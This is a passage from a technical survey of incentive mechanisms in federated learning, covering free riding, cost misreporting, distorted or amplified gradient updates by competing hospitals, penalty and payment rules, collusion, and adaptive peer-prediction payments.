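- Up to m*, a participant gets only the accuracy its own data would give, a(m).
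- Beyond m*, accuracy rises along a straight line with a slope just above c, so each extra sample is barely worth its cost.
- When this line reaches the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data, the participant gets that model. The contribution at this point is called m_max.

No rule can get more than m_max from a participant that is free to leave. Such a participant must end up at least as well off as it would be alone, so it would contribute more only in return for a model with accuracy above the line, and beyond m_max even the full model is not that accurate.

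With five identical participants, the four outcomes compare as follows.

| Rule | Total samples | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains alone | 10,000 each | 79.0% | 0.71 |
| Free sharing | 10,000 | 79.0% | 0.77 |
| Best for the five together | 29,000 | 85.6% | 0.81 |
| Accuracy shaping | 121,000 | 90.4% | 0.71 |

Accuracy shaping collects twelve times as much data as free sharing, but it leaves participants no better off than if they had never cooperated, and worse off than with free riding. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that participants receive none of the surplus and argue that it goes to the people who use the model. This is a good argument for a hospital network, whose patients benefit from a better classifier, but a weaker one for firms that built the model for themselves.

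The coordinator could demand less, for example by giving the full model to anyone who contributes at least 5,850 samples and giving the rest a model only as accurate as one trained on their own data. Each of the five participants would then contribute exactly 5,850 samples and have a utility of 0.81. Any threshold up to m_max, about 24,300 samples here, works the same way, so the coordinator can choose how to divide the gain between the participants and the model's users.

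Accuracy shaping can also make possible a project that no participant could afford alone. If a sample costs ten times the most that one participant would pay when working alone, ten participants are just enough, because each collects a tenth of the data. However, everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, since there is no shared model to earn if nobody else contributes. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the coordinator commit some of its own data to get contributions started.

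They calculated equilibria for up to 10,000 participants whose costs were too high for any of them to work alone. Participants contributed no data under free sharing, but under accuracy shaping the total grew in proportion to the number of participants. They got these results by solving the equations, without training any models or observing anyone's choices.

### When the coordinator doesn't know the costs

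If participants' costs are private, one with a low cost can pretend to have a high one and get the full model for fewer samples. To prevent this, the coordinator can offer everyone a single accuracy curve with two slopes. Beyond the amount a high-cost participant would collect alone, accuracy first rises just fast enough to cover the high cost per sample, then only fast enough to cover the low cost. High-cost participants stop at the bend and low-cost ones continue until they earn the full model, so their choices reveal their types, as with a menu of contracts.

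Suppose a thousand samples cost either 0.8 or 1.6 percentage points, and the other participants supply 100,000 samples. The coordinator has two main options.

| | Low-cost participant | High-cost participant |
|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 24,300 samples, 90.5% accuracy | 16,000 samples, 90.3% accuracy |
| Costs hidden, separate stopping points | 24,300 samples, 90.5% accuracy | 7,800 samples, 77.2% accuracy |
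| Costs hidden, one target for both | 16,000 samples, 90.3% accuracy | 16,000 samples, 90.3% accuracy |

If each type has its own stopping point, neither does better than it would alone. The high-cost participant gets a much worse model, because a better one would lead low-cost participants to stop there too. If both types share one target, the low-cost participant keeps an information rent of 0.065 in accuracy.

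Separate stopping points collect more data when low-cost participants are common. Redoing the derivation gives a cut-off at

share of low-cost participants = low cost/high cost,

which is one half here. The paper prints low cost/(low cost + high cost), or one third. If 40% of participants had low costs, a coordinator that followed the printed rule would choose separate stopping points and collect an average of 14,400 samples from each participant, 10% fewer than with one target.

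Karimireddy and colleagues describe the worse model as a threat that the coordinator never has to carry out, which is true when the coordinator knows the participants' costs. When it doesn't, separate stopping points mean that high-cost participants receive the worse model. In a hospital network, patients at the high-cost hospitals would bear the consequences.

### Making a model worse on purpose

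A coordinator can produce a weaker model by training on part of the data or by degrading a finished model. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) suggests adding noise to the finished model or training it further on a skewed subset of data. Its scheme never returns a model worse than the participant could have trained alone, and it also pays money to those who contribute more than they would alone. For the threat of a worse model to work, the damage must be too hard to repair with a little extra training, but not so great that the participant would rather work alone.

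In ordinary federated averaging, every participant receives the current shared model in each round, so a free rider could keep the last one. Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, therefore give participants different models during training. Small errors build up when participants start each round from different models, so the method occasionally resets everyone to a common reference model. Wu, Amiri and colleagues prove that all participants eventually get the best model.

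*Aequa* (2025) objects that these resets send the full model to everybody, including free riders. It also points out that a participant who receives only some of the others' updates may happen to get the best ones. *Aequa* instead uses slimmable networks, neural networks that can run at several widths, so a narrower version can serve as a smaller reward.

The coordinator still has to decide how good a model each contribution deserves. Under the usual Shapley value, a participant that raises a group's score from 80 to 95 earns more credit for that step than one that raises a score from 10 to 20, even though the second participant doubles the score. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* uses relative improvement instead, which favours the second participant. However, Karimireddy and colleagues note that the guarantees of such rewards assume that participants are already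 willing to contribute the data they have.

### FACT's penalty, fee and prize

*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) presents FACT, a mechanism designed to prevent free riding when participants may lie about their costs. FACT gives everyone the full model but charges them for it and returns most of the money as prizes. It therefore needs participants who can pay, but no outside budget.

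With the loss function from the start of the section, each of six participants would use 10 units alone, for a loss of 20. If all six supply 10 units each, the loss per participant falls to 11.7. FACT is designed to keep each participant at 10 units, which is more than would be best for them as a group.

**The penalty.** The coordinator asks for each participant's cost per unit, works out the amount m* it would use alone, and charges

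λ(s/(2λ) + m* − m)²,

where m is the data it actually uses and s is what it would save, on balance, by withholding its last unit. Here s is 0.97, because the unit costs 1 and lowers the error by only 0.03. At m*, withholding a little more data raises the penalty by exactly as much as it saves.

The coordinator chooses λ, which sets how harsh the penalty is. At a fairly harsh setting (λ = 0.57), a participant that supplies 10 units receives a penalty of 0.4 and has a total loss of 12.1. One that supplies nothing receives a penalty of about 67.

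With the penalty alone, a participant can still gain by lying about its cost. If it claims a cost of 4 instead of 1, its target falls from 10 units to 5. It then does best to supply about 5.3 units, and its total loss drops to 7.2.

FACT therefore also charges each participant a fee equal to the gain from cooperation that is left after the penalty. For an honest participant, the gain is 20 − 11.7 = 8.3 and the penalty is 0.4, so the fee is 7.9.

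The penalty and the fee add up to the difference between the error of a model trained on the participant's own m units and the error of the shared model, so a higher penalty lowers the fee by the same amount. Before any prize, the participant's loss is 100/m + m, the same as if it were alone. It therefore does best with 10 units, whatever cost it reported, and the penalty doesn't change its behaviour once the coordinator charges the fee.

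After training, the coordinator puts participants into random groups of three. In each group, the participant that reported the middle cost wins a prize of roughly three times the average fee the others paid. In the example, the prize is 19.8. Four of the six participants end up with a loss of 20, the same as if they had never cooperated, and the two winners' losses fall almost to zero. Participants gain on average, but a risk-averse hospital might not want to enter the lottery.

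### Does FACT make the truth pay?

Since a participant's report doesn't change the sum of its charges, it affects only the chance of winning. If a fraction F of participants have costs below the reported one, that chance is

2F(1 − F),

because one rival has to be below the report and the other above it. The chance is highest, at one half, when the report is the median cost.

Bornstein and colleagues conclude that reporting costs truthfully is a dominant strategy. Their proof assumes that participants know nothing about one another's costs, and that each therefore believes its own cost is the median. A participant that believes this does best by reporting its true cost. But most participants' costs aren't the median, and some participants will know that theirs isn't.

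Suppose one participant knows that its cost of 1.56 is at the 90th percentile and that the median cost is 1. The other five participants supply 50 units, and the prize is 20. The participant's best contribution is 8 units, whatever it reports.

| | Reports 1.56 (the truth) | Reports 1 (the median) |
|---|---|---|
| Model error plus cost of data | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Fee | 10.2 | 6.1 |
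| Chance of winning | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Expected prize | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Expected loss | 21.4 | 15.0 |

The lie lowers the participant's expected loss by 6.4. Its penalty is higher because it delivers less data than a cost of 1 implies, but a lower fee fully offsets the increase. A participant at the 10th percentile has the same reason to overstate its cost. If everybody reports the same number, the coordinator breaks the ties at random and nobody gains by reporting something else, so the reports can become as uninformative as the prearranged answers in peer prediction.

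The damage is limited, though, because the participant at the 90th percentile supplies 8 units whether or not it lies. FACT can therefore still prevent this kind of free riding even when it no longer reveals participants' costs.

A false report of data use is more serious. Suppose a participant claims to have trained on 10 units but trains on none, while the other five supply 50. Its loss before any prize is 10.3 (8.3 in charges plus 2 in model error), compared with 20 for honest work. FACT assumes that the coordinator knows how much data each participant used, but in practice the coordinator would need a test or an audit to find out.

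### What the FACT experiments measured

Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers with 16 participants, each holding 3,125 images from CIFAR-10 or 3,750 from MNIST. The participants had similar data in some runs and different mixes of image classes in others. Compared with training alone, FACT reduced average loss by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on MNIST. Ordinary federated learning did better still when every participant supplied its full share, but that comparison leaves out the free riding that FACT is meant to prevent.

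In the test of truthfulness, the average gain was highest when participants reported their true costs, but the set-up made this almost inevitable. For each participant, Bornstein and colleagues drew the rivals' costs from a normal distribution centred on that participant's true cost, with a standard deviation of one tenth of it, so the true cost was always at the median. Inflating it by 10% moved the reported cost to the 84th percentile and cut the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.27.

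If all participants had faced one common distribution of the same shape, the participant at the 90th percentile would have gained the most by understating its cost by about 11%.

A further experiment divided HAM10000, a collection of images of pigmented skin lesions, among ten simulated hospitals with 801 training images each. Taking part in FACT lowered their average loss by nearly 66% compared with training alone. Bornstein and colleagues worry that a small hospital that struggles to collect more data would overstate its costs to get away with contributing less. But such a hospital probably knows that its costs are above the median, and under FACT it would do better to understate them.

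The training runs were real, but the participants' decisions again came from formulas, so the results don't show how hospital managers would react to an entry fee and a lottery.

### When it matters whose data they are

Karimireddy and colleagues and the theory behind FACT treat one participant's data as a perfect substitute for another's. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop this assumption. They trained models on handwriting from two people, keeping the total number of samples fixed and varying each person's share. The loss on one writer's handwriting fell steadily as that writer's share grew.

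In their model, each participant wants to keep its error on its own kind of data below a limit with a given probability, at the lowest possible cost. Each could reach this target alone at an acceptable cost.

Suppose 90% of tumours at Alice's hospital are type A and 10% are type B, while the proportions are reversed at Bob's. A model can recognise a type only if its training data includes an example. Both hospitals want an 80% chance of an error below 5%, so the data must include both types. One case from each hospital is enough, since the pair has an 82% chance of covering both types. But if Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs 16 cases to have an 80% chance of including a type B tumour. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, Alice can't supply fewer cases without missing her target, and Bob has no reason to contribute because her cases already meet his.

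With three hospitals, there may be no stable arrangement at all, at least if each hospital has to make a definite choice. Procaccia and colleagues construct a case with three types of tumour. Each hospital mainly needs the model to see the type most common among its own patients, and one sample of its own makes this likely enough. But one sample from a particular neighbour is also just enough:

- Hospital 1 can skip its sample if hospital 2 contributes.
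- Hospital 2 can skip its sample if hospital 3 contributes.
- Hospital 3 can skip its sample if hospital 1 contributes.

If hospital 1 contributes, hospital 3 doesn't. Hospital 2 then has to contribute, so hospital 1 would rather stop. If hospital 1 stops, hospital 3 has to contribute, hospital 2 stops, and hospital 1 has to start again. In every equilibrium, hospitals choose at random whether to contribute.

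Smoother preferences can prevent such cycles. In Maleki and colleagues' model, participants weigh a gradual benefit against their costs and adjust how much data they use each round. Under the paper's conditions, they converge to a unique equilibrium, which makes their behaviour predictable. However, there can still be a lot of free riding at a stable equilibrium.

Even the best equilibrium can be wasteful, because a hospital that already meets its target contributes nothing, although a few of its cases might save another hospital a great deal of work. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the ratio of the total contribution in the best equilibrium to the smallest total that would satisfy everyone has no upper limit. However, the ratio grows slowly as the error limit tightens. With 90% confidence, the formula in their proof gives a ratio of 3 for an error limit of 1% and 7 for a limit of one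 in a million.

### Paying for honest descriptions of data

Procaccia and colleagues propose that a coordinator decide how many samples each participant supplies. To inform that decision, each participant reports how often each pair of candidate models would disagree on its data, so no individual records leave the hospital. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but when the set of candidate models is finite, a linear program finds a plan whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In a test on handwriting with 50 candidate models, the linear program's plan used 4.2 times as many samples as necessary.

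Participants might misdescribe their data to get a smaller share of the work. The coordinator prevents this by paying each one

(cost per sample × samples supplied) + a constant.

The payment exactly covers the cost of the samples, so a participant doesn't care how many it supplies, only whether the final model meets its target. An honest report guarantees that the model will, because the plan satisfies every participant's reported target. A false report can't make the participant better off and may leave it with a model that doesn't work for its own patients. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, although a lie that doesn't affect the outcome leaves the participant no worse off.

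Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no other payment rule achieves this for two participants if each participant's report can affect its own payment only through the samples it must supply. They conclude that some outside budget or cost sharing is unavoidable.

The constant can be negative, so the coordinator can recover money through a membership fee. Suppose each case costs Alice or Bob 0.05, and a working model is worth 1 to each of them. Working alone, each would spend 0.80 on 16 cases and keep 0.20. Under the plan, the coordinator reimburses each of them 0.05 for one case. It could also charge each a flat fee of 0.50, which would more than cover the reimbursements and leave each with 0.50.

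But the fee can't depend on a hospital's own report, or the hospital would have a reason to lie again. So the coordinator can't charge each hospital what the plan saves it, because the savings depend on data that the hospital itself describes. A flat fee has to be low enough that the hospital with the least to gain still joins, and if the plan is expensive, fees that low may not cover the payments.

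The payments also don't stop a hospital from profiting by overstating its cost per sample or by supplying fewer samples than it claims. Procaccia and colleagues treat the cost as known, for example because a contract with an annotation company fixes it. They also assume that participants supply the number of samples the coordinator prescribes, and they suggest cryptographic proofs or auditable records to enforce this.

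## Keeping competitors from distorting their updates

Payments for effort and audits of training do not stop a hospital from altering its update afterwards. It might do so to spoil a rival's classifier, or it might mean no harm but have unusual patients and want the shared model to suit them better than an equal average would. A hospital trying to harm a rival typically adds noise, while one that wants to pull the model towards its own data exaggerates its update.

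### A game between rivals

Dorner and colleagues model rivalry with a single round in which N participants estimate one number, such as a tumour's average doubling time. Each is supposed to send the average of its own records, and the coordinator returns the mean of all the messages. A participant's reward is

(average squared error of its rivals) − λ × (its own squared error),

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors.

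Participants may add random noise with variance α² or a deliberate shift b to their messages. A participant that cheats knows what it added, so it can subtract its distortion from the coordinator's answer. Its competitors can't, but they can defend themselves by giving weight β to their own records and 1 − β to the shared average.

Suppose there are six hospitals, and each would have an expected squared error of 1 working alone. If all six are honest, each has an error of 1/6, or about 0.17. If one hospital adds noise with α = 3, it raises each rival's error by α²/N² = 9/36 = 0.25, to 0.42, while its own stays at 0.17.

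The rivals then rely more on their own records. If the others' distortions add D to the error of the shared average, the best weight on one's own records is

β = D/(D + 1 − 1/N).

This is below 1 for any finite D, so a rival always gives the shared average some weight, and adding noise always hurts that rival further. Every hospital therefore wants to add more noise, and no equilibrium exists in which everyone's distortions are finite. As the noise grows, the shared average becomes worthless and the hospitals fall back on their own records.

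Dorner and colleagues also consider participants who are reluctant to send very implausible messages. If participants add only noise, with a standard deviation of at most A, they all choose a standard deviation of exactly A.

| Limit on noise, A | Weight on own records | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A coordinator that can reject absurd messages therefore keeps much of the benefit of cooperation even without payments.

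### Charging for distance from the average

To remove the motive altogether, Dorner and colleagues charge each participant C times the squared distance between its message and the average message. They then divide each participant's penalty equally among the others. The right C follows from what happens when one participant adds noise:

1. The noise raises its rivals' average error, and so its own reward, by at most α²/N². The gain is smaller if the rivals defend themselves.
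2. Its message moves away from the average. Because the message is itself part of the average, the penalty rises by C(N − 1)²α²/N² instead of by the full Cα².
3. The noise also moves the average away from the rivals' messages, so they pay more too. The cheat's share of those payments is Cα²/N².
4. Adding these up, the cheat's net gain is at most (α²/N²) × (1 − C((N − 1)² − 1)).

Cheating therefore loses money whenever C is above 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/24, or about 0.042, for six hospitals. At C = 0.05, the hospital with α = 3 gains 0.25 from its rivals' errors and 0.01 from their penalties, but pays an extra 0.31. With only two participants, no value of C deters cheating, because both are always equally far from the average and their payments cancel.

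An honest hospital's message also differs from the average by chance, so the hospital expects to pay 0.042 at this rate. It expects to receive the same amount from the others, so its expected net payment is zero.

The same calculation applies to a deliberate shift, except that adding no shift is best only if the others don't shift either, whereas adding no noise is best whatever they do. Everyone being honest is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but honesty is not a dominant strategy. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria also exist, but expect participants to find them hard to coordinate on. A participant benefits from joining if λ is above N/(N − 1)², or 0.24 here, and the others are honest.

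The formula puts errors and money on one scale, so the coordinator needs to know how much a rival's error is worth to a participant. If a hospital would pay twice what the coordinator assumes to spoil a competitor's estimate, the coordinator has to double C.

### Sending suspects a noisier answer

A coordinator that can't collect money can instead add noise to each participant's copy of the average. The noise has a variance of C times the squared distance between that participant's message and the average, so a saboteur's own estimate gets worse along with its rivals'.

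Honest hospitals also receive some noise, and the accuracy they lose isn't transferred to anyone else, as a payment would be. At the honest equilibrium, each hospital's squared error is (C + 1/N)/(1 + C), compared with 1/N when payments are possible.

The scheme also has a loophole. A hospital that ignores the coordinator's answer and uses only its own records loses nothing from the noise, so it can distort its message without limit. Dorner and colleagues missed this in earlier versions of their paper. They discovered it while using a language model to help translate their results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The corrected theorem applies only to participants whose weight on their own records stays below a cap, and raising the cap means punishing more harshly. For six hospitals with λ = 1, the formulas give:

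| C | Highest weight on own records the theorem covers | Honest hospitals' squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

A hospital with plenty of good records of its own may care very little about the shared answer, so this method can't deter it from distorting its updates, but the version with payments can.

### Repeated training steps

In real training, participants send many updates. Dorner and colleagues analyse a version in which each update is a gradient, computed from a participant's data, that gives the direction and size of a change to the model. At every step, the coordinator averages the gradients, adjusts the model, and charges and redistributes the same penalty.

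The result is slightly weaker here because the proof only bounds the benefit of noise by an amount proportional to α, while the penalty grows with α². Participants might therefore still gain from adding very small amounts of noise, but the coordinator can make this range as narrow as it likes by raising C. The model then converges about as fast as with honest participants. The theorem requires at least three participants and a strongly convex loss. It also assumes that saboteurs fix their noise levels in advance and add only noise that averages zero, so it doesn't cover a participant that pushes the model steadily in one direction.

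Dorner and colleagues tested the penalty on two neural-network tasks that this theory doesn't cover. The first was recognizing handwritten characters from the 3,597 writers in the FeMNIST dataset, and the second was judging the sentiment of Twitter posts. Each writer or Twitter user was a participant, and three randomly chosen participants sent gradients at each of 10,650 steps. A third of the participants added noise. The simulated reward for this group was the final model's loss minus their net penalties, so they gained only by making the model worse.

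| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when everyone was honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in the model's loss from noise | 0.042 at noise level 9 | 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| Highest penalty rate C discussed | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Total that 90% of honest participants stayed below at that rate | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With high enough penalties, the best noise level was close to zero on both tasks. On FeMNIST, a quarter of the rate in the table was enough to make noise level 9 unprofitable. The safety margin was much narrower on Twitter, where an honest participant at the 90th percentile paid almost half of what the damage from the noise was worth.

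The experimenters set a noise level for the whole run and calculated what these participants would have earned with it. The participants didn't learn or choose anything, so a saboteur that varied its noise might do better.

### Pulling the model towards one's own data

Participants who don't compete can still have a reason to cheat. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example in which four participants train a model with a single parameter. The values that suit them best are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and honest training settles at 1.25. If the participant that prefers 0 triples its gradients, training settles at about 0.94. That participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the participant that prefers 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The average loss rises from 2.47 to 2.62, but the other two participants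 also gain a little, so a coordinator can't count on them to complain.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, work out the long-run effect when participants estimate a mean without a server. Multiplying one's gradients by a has the same effect as counting one's data a times. If a participant's own mean is a distance d from the overall mean, honest training leaves it with a squared error of d². Amplification reduces this to

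(N/(a + N − 1))² × d²

and raises the average error across all participants by ((a − 1)/(a + N − 1))² × d².

With ten participants and a = 3, the cheat's squared error falls to (10/12)², or about 69%, of its level under honest reporting. If d = 6, the final estimate is 5 away from the cheat's own mean instead of 6, so the cheat's squared error falls from 36 to 25. The average squared error across all ten participants rises by 1, so the total rises by 10. Since the cheat's error falls by 11, the other nine participants' errors rise by a combined 21.

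This is the same advantage that a hospital gets by inflating its patch count, but here there is no count to audit. It can also escalate, because if all ten triple their gradients, their weights are equal again and each could get ahead by tripling its own once more.

Dorner and colleagues' theorems don't cover amplification. Their single-round analysis assumes that a shift is unrelated to the error in the participant's own average, but a hospital that triples its average also triples the error. Chakarov and colleagues therefore designed a separate payment rule for a coordinator with a server. Under this rule, participants can make only a small profit by exaggerating, and in the experiments it removed the incentive to manipulate.

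### Payments between neighbours

Chen and Wang handle both amplification and noise, and they do without a server. As in gossip learning, neighbours exchange models, so each can see how the other's has moved. For every participant, both neighbours calculate

J = ‖w(next) − 2w(now) + w(previous)‖²,

where w is the participant's model. J measures how abruptly its movement has changed. The participant with the larger J pays its neighbour C times the difference between their two values.

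Suppose a model has one parameter, and an honest hospital moves it from 1.00 to 1.10 to 1.18. The step shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so J is 0.02² = 0.0004. Its neighbour moves the parameter from 1.00 to 1.10 and then, by amplifying its gradient, to 1.40. The neighbour's J is 0.20² = 0.04, which is 0.0396 higher, so it pays 0.0396 × C. Comparing step sizes would also detect the cheat, but honest participants take large steps too, especially early in training. Subtracting one step from the next removes most of this ordinary movement.

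Chen and Wang prove three things for convex losses, provided that C rises and the training steps shrink at suitable rates:

- If everyone else is honest, a participant's total gain from cheating stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. In each round, the largest manipulation that could pay off shrinks towards zero. They point out that in Chakarov and colleagues' scheme, the limit on the total gain keeps growing with the number of rounds.
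- Training converges to the model that minimises the participants' average loss, even if they all make manipulations small enough to be profitable. With a strongly convex loss, the squared distance from that model shrinks at least as fast as 1/R^v after R rounds, where the designer picks v between 1/2 and 2/3. At v = 0.6, reducing this bound tenfold takes about 46 times as many rounds.
- Payments always sum to zero, because every payment goes from one participant to another. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments generally lack this property.

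Honesty is only an approximate equilibrium, because participants may still gain slightly from cheating. Halving the limit on that gain requires roughly doubling C, which also doubles what an honest participant pays when its model moves more abruptly than its neighbour's. These payments by honest participants shrink towards zero as training goes on.

The proof also assumes that a participant's gradient barely changes when its model barely changes. This is reasonable if the participant uses all its data in every round. If it draws a new random batch each time, its gradient changes with the batch, and J rises even though the participant is honest. Amplifying a gradient also amplifies this noise, so cheating should still cost more than honesty. But an honest hospital with small or varied batches could end up paying its neighbours throughout the run.

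In experiments, Chen and Wang connected five participants in a ring, two of them cheats and three honest, and gave them different mixes of data. The participants trained models to recognise FeMNIST characters and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Without payments, the cheats' average utility rose as they amplified their gradients or added noise. With payments and a large enough C, honesty gave them the highest utility. When the cheats chose the manipulation that benefited them most, the model lost accuracy without payments and was more accurate with them.

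These results are encouraging because the experiments used neural networks and had two participants cheating at once, neither of which the theorems cover. But the experiments used a gentler payment schedule than the theory requires. With the FeMNIST settings, the theoretical C grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the experimental formula only doubles C over 10,000 rounds.

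### Rivals and worst-case attackers

Byzantine-robust aggregation limits the damage that distorted updates can do, without trying to change participants' motives. For example, it can replace the average of the updates with their median, which a few extreme values can't move far.

| | Dorner and colleagues, with payments | Chen and Wang | Byzantine-robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cheat | Any participant, acting alone for gain | Any participant, acting alone for gain | A limited share of participants, acting together for any reason |
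| How it works | Makes cheating unprofitable | Makes all but slight cheating unprofitable | Limits the effect of cheating |
| What it needs | A server that sees each update, and payments | Payments between neighbours | A server that sees each update |
| Error that remains | About the same as with honest participants | Shrinks to zero with more rounds | In the worst case, an amount that depends on the attackers' share |

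The robust guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for attackers who will accept any loss. In Dorner and colleagues' one-round game, everybody is self-interested and nobody wants to cheat, so the error still falls in proportion to 1/N. But penalties don't stop a saboteur who is willing to lose money. Chen and Wang concede that, under their rule, a malicious participant could even collect money from its neighbours by always using very small gradients. The same weakness could attract free riders, although Chen and Wang argue that skipping the training would leave them with a worse model.

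A coordinator can combine robust aggregation with penalties. In a further FeMNIST test, Dorner and colleagues replaced the average with the median. The same amount of noise then did less harm, but saboteurs could do as much damage as before by adding more. Penalties based on the distance from the median still made adding noise unprofitable. For hospitals, I would start with robust aggregation, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and add penalties if the hospitals really compete.

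### Collusion, unusual patients and unpaid bills

Both payment rules assume that participants act independently. Dorner and colleagues expect their penalty to withstand small coalitions, though they don't prove it, and they warn that a large one could move the average towards itself. With six hospitals, even two are a problem. Suppose the colluders all shift their messages by the same b and subtract the combined effect from the answer they receive. The penalty formula then gives:

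| Colluding hospitals | Net payment by each | C needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 × Cb² | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.27 × Cb² | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | No C is enough |
| 4 | Each receives 0.13 × Cb² | No C is enough |

Deterring two hospitals that collude takes eight times the penalty that deters one acting alone. If three of the six hospitals collude, they are exactly as far from the average as the three honest ones, so no hospital makes a net payment. If four collude, the two honest hospitals end up paying them.

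Raising C enough to deter two cheats would also penalize honest hospitals with unusual patients. If a hospital's true average is 3 away from everyone else's, its expected net payment is 6C, which is 0.25 at the value of C that deters one cheat and 2.0 at the value that deters two. Joining is worth 0.8 to a typical hospital with λ = 1. The theory avoids this by assuming that participants can't tell in advance whether their data are unusual, but a children's hospital knows that its data are. As with the payments based on other hospitals' data, it could respond by staying out or by hiding the difference in its report.

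The penalty also does not depend on motive, so a hospital that adds noise to protect its patients' privacy pays as much as one that adds the same noise to hurt a rival. Dorner and colleagues recommend keeping C as low as possible and using the scheme only among firms whose data plausibly come from a common distribution. The six hospitals could agree on a standard amount of privacy noise, so that none pays more than the others for it.

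Finally, someone has to enforce the payments. Under Chen and Wang's rule, two neighbours can check each other's arithmetic, but the rule doesn't stop the one that owes money from leaving the network. Dorner and colleagues note that their scheme could also run without a server if participants publish their messages and can credibly commit to the payments. A deposit would provide that commitment, but someone trustworthy has to hold it, which brings back part of the central authority that Chen and Wang set out to remove. Hospitals that already have a coordinator could leave their deposits with it and sign a contract before training begins. They would also have to give up secure aggregation, because the penalty depends on individual updates.

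## Running a mechanism over many rounds and checking that it works

Most payment rules rely on the coordinator knowing numbers such as how accurate each hospital is or what its work costs. A coordinator that runs many rounds can estimate these numbers from past reports. But the estimates are only as good as the reports, and participants report honestly only if the payments are already roughly right.

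### Learning the right payment

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this circularity. In its setting, several participants each examine the same item at a cost and report one of a few labels. The coordinator pays them by peer prediction.

In the earlier labelling example, half of the patches show cancer, each hospital is right 90% of the time, and the two hospitals agree on 82% of patches. If examining a patch costs 10 cents, a coordinator that knows all this can pay each hospital 15.6 cents for every match and charge it 15.6 cents for every mismatch. An honest hospital then expects to earn (0.82 − 0.18) × 15.6 = 10 cents per patch, which equals its cost, and one that guesses expects to earn nothing on average.

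This payment is as low as possible, but it leaves no margin if the hospitals are less accurate than assumed. If both are right only 80% of the time, honest work earns 5.6 cents, too little to give either hospital a reason to do it. A larger payment would make honest work worthwhile in more cases but cost more.

| Lowest accuracy the payment allows for | Payment or charge per patch | Expected pay at 90% accuracy |
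|---|---|---|
| 66% | €1.00 | €0.64 |
| 75% | €0.40 | €0.26 |
| 85% | €0.20 | €0.13 |
| 90% | €0.16 | €0.10 |

The coordinator should therefore start near the top of the table and move down as it learns. Han and colleagues' algorithm, DRAM, does this in four steps:

1. In a warm-up phase, the coordinator buys true labels from an outside expert and pays participants for each report that matches them.
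2. It uses the reports to estimate how often a peer gives each label when a participant gives a certain one.
3. It calculates new payments with a safety margin δ. Honest work must earn at least δ more than it costs, every lie must earn at least δ less than that cost, and guessing must lose at least δ. Among the payments that satisfy these conditions, the coordinator picks those with the smallest maximum, κ.
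4. It keeps these payments for a fixed period, then returns to step 2 with all the data so far. Each period is twice as long as the one before.

The margin works because errors in the estimates have a limited effect. If no event's probability is off by more than η, no expected payment is off by more than 2κη, so honesty remains the best choice as long as the margin δ is at least 2κη. The coordinator keeps κ small partly for this reason. The error η shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so four times as much data roughly halves the margin needed.

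Han and colleagues measure the cost of not knowing the participants by *regret*, the total payment above the cost of the work. The overpayment per task falls as 1/√t, so with N participants and T tasks the total grows as N√T, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many tasks, the total overpayment is about ten times as large. They also prove that no scheme that keeps participants honest with high probability can beat this rate in the worst case. This is because two groups of participants can be so alike that T reports barely distinguish them, yet the cheapest payments for one group would fail with the other.

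One simulation had three participants, with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72%, choose among three labels for a million tasks. In 1,000 runs, honesty was always the best choice, by at least 0.074 when the work cost 0.3.

The warm-up is the expensive part. It took roughly 100,000 tasks with expert labels at 3 each, so the labels alone cost about 300,000, compared with 900,000 for all the participants' work over the whole run. A platform with millions of tasks might accept this, but six hospitals would struggle to find 100,000 trusted labels, and if they did, they could use them as a test set instead.

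Paying for correct answers can also fail when one label is rare. If 10% of patches show cancer and a hospital is right 80% of the time, then 69% of the patches it judges cancerous are healthy, so the hospital would earn more by always answering "healthy". Paying nine times as much for a correctly reported cancer as for a correctly reported healthy patch would fix this.

### Participants who think ahead

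DRAM assumes that participants care only about the current round, so a hospital that plans ahead could profit from looking careless. Suppose the coordinator pays €1 per correct label during the warm-up, and one hospital deliberately mislabels one patch in eight. This makes it appear 80% accurate and costs it 10 cents per patch. The coordinator sees 74% agreement instead of 82% and, leaving the safety margin aside, raises the hospital's payment from 15.6 to 20.8 cents. Honest work then earns the hospital 13.3 cents per patch instead of 10. The hospital comes out ahead if the coordinator keeps the higher payment for more than three times as many patches as the warm-up contained.

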